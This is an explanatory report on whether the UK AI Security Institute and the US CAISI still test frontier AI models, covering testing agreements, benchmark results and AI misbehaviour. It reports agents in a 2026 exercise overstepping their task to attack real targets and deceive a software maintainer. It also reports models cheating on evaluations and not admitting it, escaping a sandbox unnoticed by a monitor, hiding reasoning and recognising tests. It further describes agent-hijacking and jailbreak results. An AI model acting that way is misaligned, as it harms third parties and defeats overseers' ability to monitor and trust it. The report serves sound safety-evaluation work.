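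### How much a renaming should change a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability after new evidence, and it shows why both camps could look at the same renaming and keep their views. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a government is abandoning its work on serious AI risks. The observer also thinks that a government abandoning the work would rename its institute 90 per cent of the time, and that a government continuing the work would do so 60 per cent of the time, for political reasons. These numbers are only an illustration. After a renaming, the probability of abandonment is:

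(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Of a hundred such governments, 30 would be abandoning the work, and 27 of those would rename their institutes. Another 42 would rename their institutes but continue the work. Of the 69 governments that renamed their institutes, 27, or 39 per cent, would therefore be abandoning the work. The observer should be somewhat more worried than before, but should still think abandonment is the less likely explanation.

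The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, here 0.90 to 0.60, or 1.5 to 1. If both hypotheses predict a sign about equally well, seeing it gives little reason to prefer either. With the same numbers, keeping the old name would have been much more informative, cutting the probability of abandonment from 30 to about 10 per cent, because hardly any government that was giving up would have kept the word "safety". Vance's speech is limited evidence for the same reason. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that some of its main themes were "roughly in line with what was expected", so an observer who had followed the new administration had already allowed for them.

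A pessimist can accept the formula but dispute the 60 per cent. If a government committed to the work would rename its institute only 10 per cent of the time, the formula gives a 79 per cent chance of abandonment. Obernolte's bill is a reason to think a committed government would rename its institute fairly often, at least in Washington. But the discarded name with "Safety" in it suggests that the administration did not have to remove the word, which supports a lower estimate.

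The second renaming does not double the strength of the case for a retreat. If the two were independent signs of the same retreat, the 39 per cent would rise to about 49. But if Kyle was mostly reacting to the mood in Washington, they share a cause and the second adds less.

### Five checks

Better evidence would be activities that a government would be unlikely to carry out if it were abandoning the work, or unlikely to stop if it were continuing it. The critics and the defenders named most of these in 2025.

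1. Testing before release continues. Kelly's agreements gave the US institute access to unreleased models, and a government that had lost interest would let such access lapse or leave it unused. Assessments of models already on sale don't meet this check.

2. Work on alignment and loss of control continues. Hogarth said that the UK institute would keep at it, and Lovely noticed its absence from the American list. An institute could pass the first check by testing only for weapons and hacking and still fail this one.

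3. Money and staff hold up. Carson asked for resources as soon as the US centre had its new name. So did the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that supported the change, according to CIO Dive. Cuts are harder to explain away than a name, because they win little goodwill from anyone who values the work.

4. The institutes publish their findings and reach them independently. Khlaaf wanted evaluators kept apart from industry, and Carvão and colleagues asked for transparency in how the US centre set its standards. The UK institute had meanwhile removed "public accountability" from its website as a reason for evaluating models. If outsiders never see the results, they can't tell a rigorous test from a favour to the developer.

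5. Findings can change what a developer does. Kyle's promised law would have made testing compulsory, while Lutnick ruled out regulation. Neither body started out with legal force, so failing this check would not prove a retreat. It would still support the pessimists' final step, that states will not restrain developers, even if the institutes passed the other four.

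## Does the UK institute still test AI models before release?

The UK institute still tests AI models before release. In July 2026 it had early access to recent frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and in December it published results from a pre-release version of an Anthropic model. It still studies loss of control over AI. But its tests may be getting less informative, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

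### How the institute tests an unreleased model

The institute gets the models it tests under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Shepparton News. Since it was renamed the AI Security Institute, it has added to these agreements, signing a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and starting work with Microsoft in May 2026 on evaluating dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards. It doesn't test every model. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute lacked the capacity to evaluate every release, so it chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities.

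AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes what the testers receive. They work with a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during development. They send it prompts over an API, the kind of connection that customers' software uses. Developers provide some checkpoints before release, and some with different safeguards from the public version. The safeguards matter because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could tell somebody who got past the safeguards. For some cyber tests, developers let the institute switch off the filters that normally block hacking.

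The tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, abilities that would help a model evade human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. In several of these areas the institute compares models with people. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry, and had people with doctorates or similar experience answer them. These experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. The best models of 2025 scored up to about 61 per cent in biology, which is 60 per cent higher than the experts' score in relative terms.

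When the institute's staff attack a model's safeguards, they look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. The developer can fix the weaknesses they find and measure progress by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

The institute does not pass or fail models. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, said the tests were not meant to label models "safe" or "unsafe", and that the institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the results. Until December 2025, the institute shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its directors can also write to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI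 Security Institute* (2026).

### The record before and after the renaming

By October 2024, the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had published results on four language models and carried out several pre-deployment tests. By December 2025, it had evaluated more than 30 models. That total includes evaluations under both names, and the institute has not published how many of those models it tested before release, so these figures can't be used to compare testing rates before and after the name change. By its own count, its technical team has grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 people.

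The institute has published tests of these closed models by name:

| Published | Model | Main subject | Known to be a pre-release test |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (Anthropic) | Pre-deployment evaluation, jointly with the US centre | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Pre-deployment evaluation, jointly with the US centre | Yes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Alignment | Opus 4.5 only |
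| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Hacking | No |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Hacking | No |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Unauthorised attacks in simulations | No |
| December 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | How easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour | Yes |

A "no" in the last column means that the institute didn't say in its published description whether the test came before or after release. Since the two joint evaluations of 2024, the institute has mostly published on one subject at a time, so outsiders can't tell which models went through a full set of tests before release.

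Parliamentary testimony gives better evidence of continued early access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute had received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Testing was still voluntary, though Narayan did not rule out a law requiring it. The December results include a model that the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story. This also suggests early access, since a developer had probably shared a model that it was not ready to announce.

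### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the institute's broadest public account of its results. It covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025 but does not name them or rank their developers. The institute usually ran each task ten times per model and tracked the best score so far.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
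| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified versions of steps a model would need to copy itself | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

One experiment measured how much a frontier model helps non-experts write a workable virology laboratory protocol, compared with using only the internet. The odds of success were 4.7 times higher with the model (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, assuming the institute used the usual level). Odds differ from probability, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the model group would have. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but the institute says its internal studies found that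 novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

The safeguard results are mixed. The jump from ten minutes to seven hours came from comparing two models on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Other models and subjects were much easier to attack, and the testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. Differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Because greater ability doesn't by itself make a model safer, a government has to test the safeguards directly to find out whether a developer has protected its model well.

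Some of these figures are now out of date. In 2025, models usually got stuck early in the institute's simulated attacks on whole networks. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one. The institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, but in May 2026 it reported faster doubling. It planned to publish the report regularly, but its blog had not announced a second edition by late October 2026.

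### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses test scores to work out a warning time. The testers found the first closed model that had performed about as well as a new open-weight one, then counted the months between the two releases.

They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

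GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. "The Last Ones" imitated a company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

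GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The headline gap of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the long attack.

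The institute gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them than ranges. When a model stalls in a range, the reason is also hard to tell, since it may have lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. And the simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

The earlier gap of six to ten months came from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The institute hasn't published those tests in detail, so outsiders can't verify that the gap narrowed. It used 70 of its current 96 tasks so that it could compare the new results with older ones. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

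The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs, although each would probably get less far. Safeguards made little difference, because DeepSeek's model refused only occasionally and the testers got past refusals by trying again.

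These models were already in circulation, but the results show why early access is useful. A tester who finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased closed model can warn defenders some months before people can download a similar model without working safeguards. The study doesn't show that the gap will stay the same. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026, and the institute would not predict when open models would catch up. Later in July, a joint test with the US centre found that another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models. The Decoder considered this consistent with the earlier estimate.

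### Persuasion and emotional dependence

Kyle ended the work on bias, but the institute kept studying how AI affects people. Its best-known study of this kind appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025, almost ten months after the renaming. The researchers asked people for their views on political issues, had them discuss the issues with a language model, and measured how much their views had changed.

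Larger models were more persuasive, but additional training had a bigger effect than size. Small open-weight models trained specifically for persuasion could rival much larger commercial ones. Instructing a model to fill the conversation with facts was the most effective strategy, but it also made the model's claims less accurate. The results matter beyond national security because they bear on election campaigns and advertising as much as on foreign propaganda.

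Another study by the institute was more reassuring. Its survey of nearly 2,500 British voters found that 32 per cent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and both groups came to believe less misinformation. The two studies are compatible because a model set up to persuade behaves differently from one answering a voter's questions.

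The institute also studied emotional reliance on AI. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily. When a companion chatbot service went down, hourly posts in an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many users described anxiety or disrupted sleep. People who post during an outage are likely to be unusually attached to the service, so their posts are weak evidence of how common such dependence is.

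Some of this work may have begun before February 2025, so publication dates alone are poor evidence that it survived. But the human influence team has kept producing new research. In April 2026 it published a paper on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and in June it published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* lists four specific vacancies from October 2026, including one for the team's engineering lead. None of the post-renaming studies on the institute's blog has bias as its stated subject, so Kyle's exclusion seems to have held.

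### Loss of control and the July 2026 incident

The institute funds alignment research at other organisations and runs its own tests for loss of control. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without help. The self-replication scores in the Trends Report come from 11 of these tests. The tasks are simplified. In 2025, models were much better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at keeping a copy running.

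The institute also looked for sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Models could sandbag when testers told them to. But the institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging on its own initiative. A model could still have sandbagged without writing down its reasoning.

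In July 2026 the institute saw models misbehave outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise to compare an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. The models worked as agents, using tools and carrying out many steps without supervision. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

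In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute found no resulting harm but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs overall, or about 8 per cent, but in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. The other run was GPT-5.6 Sol's and included both of that model's actions. The Mythos 5 rate is hard to generalise from because some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs weren't independent.

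The test conditions made the behaviour more likely. The institute had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents which online actions were off limits. An error in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute could not establish when the agents treated their targets as real and when they treated them as part of a fictional exercise.

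Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that some commentators suspected this and similar incidents were publicity stunts to show off the developers' new tools. That would be an odd motive for the UK institute, which had to admit that its own precautions had failed. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system only after the agents had been active for days. The problem was not limited to the British government, since Anthropic separately found four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during cyber tests built by an outside partner.

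The institute stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most evaluation work only around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any model that a developer released during those two months may have missed the most demanding cyber tests. The institute continued to study the behaviour itself, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

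### Why models are becoming harder to oversee

Because developers can't guarantee that an agent will behave, they often use a monitor, usually another language model, to review its actions or written reasoning as it works. The monitor can block an action before it does damage. In May 2026 the institute published a study, based partly on 25 expert interviews, of how such oversight might weaken. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on the institute's pre-deployment tests, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

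One such property is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute's researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without any written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A monitor has less to read when a model can do more without writing anything down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. Because the models were following instructions, the result doesn't show how often they hide things in ordinary use.

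In another test, the researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Those attempts exclude the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

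Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported similar declines in their own newest models, so the finding doesn't depend only on the institute's choice of tests. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to disguise, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The study shows that the renamed institute is still working on a danger the pessimists thought it would abandon, though its findings support their fears about the technology.

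### What the tests can miss

Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, while the cost of computing was also rising (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The article is about testers in general, and the UK institute doesn't publish how many days it gets with each model.

Testers with little time are more likely to underestimate what a model can do. In one experiment, the institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for a single model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The institute admits that it may also underestimate models because it often can't retrain them to bring out more abilities, as a determined attacker could with an open-weight model, and because it gives them less computing power than they could use.

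Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the records of a run as well as the score.

A more awkward problem is that a model may behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. In December 2025 the institute had noticed only a few cases in which models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. A year later, in one pre-launch test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the second counts runs in which the model wondered about a test, whether or not it then behaved differently. Still, good behaviour in a test now gives a government less assurance than it did in 2025. Realistic tests are also harder to build. In April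 2026 an agent inside one of the institute's own sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it.

Testing just before release can also come too late. Developers use new models internally for some time before they sell them, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while a model is still in development. In the July incident, for example, the agents did minor damage during a test. A government that gets access to a model only shortly before launch cannot see what the model has already done inside the company.

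## Does the US centre still test AI models?

The US centre still tests AI models, and it now has agreements with five leading developers, up from two when Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It tests some models before release but has not disclosed how many. Since the renaming, it has published assessments only of Chinese models that anyone could already download, and those assessments do not cover loss of control.

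### The testing agreements

Kelly oversaw the US AI Safety Institute's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the institute announced in August 2024. The centre later kept both agreements but renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

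By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total also seems to include tests of released models, because NIST gave it straight after describing work both before and after release. NIST gave no separate figure for pre-release tests. The total cannot be compared with the UK institute's "more than 30 models", because one model can go through several evaluations.

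Under the agreements, developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or no safeguards, as they do in Britain. Experts from other agencies may take part in testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group the centre convenes on AI and national security. NIST confirmed that the agreements also support testing in classified settings, but did not say whether any classified tests had taken place. The centre's remit gives it the lead only on unclassified tests.

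The centre's published work gives some independent evidence of this access. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese model with versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that lacked their system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that screen requests. The public versions have these safeguards switched on. The testers left in place the models' trained tendency to refuse, so in this case the safeguards were only reduced.

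According to NIST's news listings, the centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI at the point of purchase. This testing doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill, because a company that wants a government contract has a commercial reason to cooperate.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. DeepSeek is the Chinese developer whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention that January. The testers used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, some of them public and others built privately by the centre with universities and federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek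 AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for most of the same models on eight benchmarks, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
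|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
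| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 |

Lutnick said the evaluation proved that "American AI dominates". The scores support that claim for the best American model, usually GPT-5, but not for American models in general. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and narrowly on science. It also beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks.

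The testers compared how much it costs to reach a given level of performance with different models. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it uses many more words to finish a task. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar results across 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

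The largest differences were in security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to try to make the agent follow them instead of its user's. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

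R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These two results matter most to a business that wants to build a service on DeepSeek. They are less useful for stopping a determined criminal, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards even if it scores well in tests.

The last two measures had more to do with China than with safety. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

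### What the 2026 assessments added

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it assessed in April 2026, the centre expressed the gap between Chinese and American models in months. It borrowed a statistical method from school examinations, where some pupils are more able than others and some questions are harder. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

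p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The testers estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI put V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high, so it would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro would solve half the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

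The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied widely by task, which can't be seen from a single number for ability. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, compared with GPT-5.5's 100, but an estimated 32 per cent on a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5.5's 71.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. The centre's results differed, which is a good argument for having a government tester. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks it reported, whereas the centre committed to its set before seeing the results. The centre also used two benchmarks whose tasks were not public, so a developer was unlikely to have trained a model on the answers. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

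The September 2025 finding on cost no longer held for V4 Pro, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The centre considered GPT-5.4 mini the only American model comparable in price and performance. V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, was closer to the frontier. The centre judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, a six-month-old American model, and similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The UK institute also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on its short hacking tasks. CAISI (2026) released the assessment on 17 July, after the June halt to public reports.

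The results on GLM-5.2's security were mixed. The testers hid 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When the centre used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Its safeguards apparently responded more to a user's stated bad intentions than to the danger of the work. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

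In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters and the Chinese models without any. It chose this set-up to match what someone would get by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it privately. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service, which might block more.

### Does the centre test models to promote American ones?

Critics could object that the US government published these reports to help American companies sell AI. Lutnick's remit for the centre includes assessing "adversary" systems and working for American dominance of international standards. He used the first DeepSeek report to warn that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Trump's AI Action Plan had also ordered the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Every assessment of a particular model in NIST's list of the centre's news since June 2025 is of a Chinese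 one. A tester that publishes only the faults of foreign products can mislead buyers even if all its figures are correct.

The centre's numbers look sound. It reported that a DeepSeek model was usually cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 had resisted every public hijacking attack, which it probably would not have done if it were skewing its results to suit Lutnick. Its tables also include the American models' scores, even where they are worse than DeepSeek's. The UK institute, which has no duty to promote American AI, reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

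Some of the imbalance also has an innocent explanation, which is that American developers, whose consent the centre needs for early access, may not want their rivals to read about an unreleased model. Trade rivalry has clearly influenced which models the centre reports on and how Lutnick presents the findings, but there is much less evidence that it has influenced the measurements. The reports are therefore useful to anyone deciding whether to use a Chinese model, but they are little help in predicting whether the government would publicly criticise an American one.

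### Cheating, uplift and chemistry

Some of the centre's work is on how to test models properly, which helps other testers whatever country a model comes from. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) describes a tool the centre's staff built to search the records of their past evaluations for cheating. Agents can run programs and sometimes browse the internet, which gives them more ways to cheat. NIST noted that METR, an American research group that evaluates AI, had already seen models alter the tests or the scoring code, often successfully.

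Hamin and Edelman recommend that testers read the records of each run, close loopholes in the tasks and tell the model plainly what it may not do. Stating the rules also makes scores easier to compare, because one tester may count an internet search as cheating and another may allow it. Clear rules may not be enough. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested for cheating tried to cheat in hacking challenges. The models did not reliably admit it when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning, according to CyberScoop.

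The centre has turned some of this experience into guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, about tests a computer can run and mark without human participants. A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators choose an explicit model for analysing their results, as the centre did when it estimated how far V4 Pro was behind. In November 2026 NIST also published a draft by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of the attack. Corrupting a model's training data, for instance, calls for different defences from tricking the finished model.

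Uplift is harder to measure than a benchmark score because it depends on the person using the model. A chatbot that answers every chemistry question correctly gives no uplift to a professor who already knows the answers, and may give little to a beginner who can't carry out the instructions. Measuring uplift usually takes an experiment with people, like the UK institute's virology study. The centre's draft guidance on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. This work is directly relevant to Lutnick's remit, which lists chemical weapons among the main risks.

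The centre's work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, addresses the same danger more cheaply. In February 2025 they agreed to do joint research, and 20 months later Scale published their first benchmark, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions chosen by experts and reviewed by people with doctorates. DualChem deliberately asks about procedures that could serve either a legitimate laboratory or a weapon-maker, whereas earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

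Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. On average, the models answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models did not refuse more often when a question carried a high risk and little benefit, although the researchers had expected them to. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

DualChem's scores measure uplift only indirectly, because no novices took part and a model's correct answer may be one that anyone could find in a textbook. Scale also has a commercial interest in the method, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about. But he also argued, fairly, that governments need their own tests because models do better on widely available ones, which developers have trained on. Scale kept the DualChem questions private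 for that reason.

### What is missing, and whether it was there before

None of the centre's assessments of Chinese models tests whether a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists shutdown. The UK institute has published results on deception and self-copying. The US centre may run similar tests privately under its agreements, but NIST described their purpose only as national security, product improvement and understanding the international competition.

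Since October 2026 the centre has at least covered loss of control in its guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which the centre wrote with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, is about agents that take significant actions without being told to and break their operator's controls in the process. It covers only the model's own misbehaviour, not cases where an attacker has hijacked the agent. The agencies advise developers to limit what agents can reach, watch for attempts to copy a model, prepare ways to shut agents down quickly and tell the government when something goes wrong. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the practices as voluntary.

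This document shows that the centre has not given up on loss of control. However, the agencies are telling companies how to contain an agent, not measuring how likely a particular model is to need containing. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their evaluators, has urged NIST to also address the danger of companies using powerful agents internally to automate their own AI research.

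The pessimists have a weaker case if they blame the 2025 renaming for this gap. Raimondo's strategy had not named loss of control either, and the US AI Safety Institute's main draft guidance for developers covered managing misuse. The institute's testing programme was also smaller than the centre's, with two agreements and two pre-release evaluations published jointly with the British.

Those two evaluations do point to a real loss. In late 2024, outsiders could read a US government account of how an American model had performed before its release. The centre has since gained access to more developers and models, but the assessments it has published have been of Chinese ones. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the centre, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to check it. He wrote after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that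 their systems had hacked outside organisations during tests. He wants powerful models to face consistent checks against safety benchmarks that the public can see and understand.

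## Who in the US government now controls the tests and sees the results?

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, now decides which AI models fall under the government's main testing scheme. The tests behind that decision are classified and cover only hacking. The US centre still tests models under its own agreements with developers, but in June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing its reviews. Its staff now report informally to the White House.

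### Executive Order 14409
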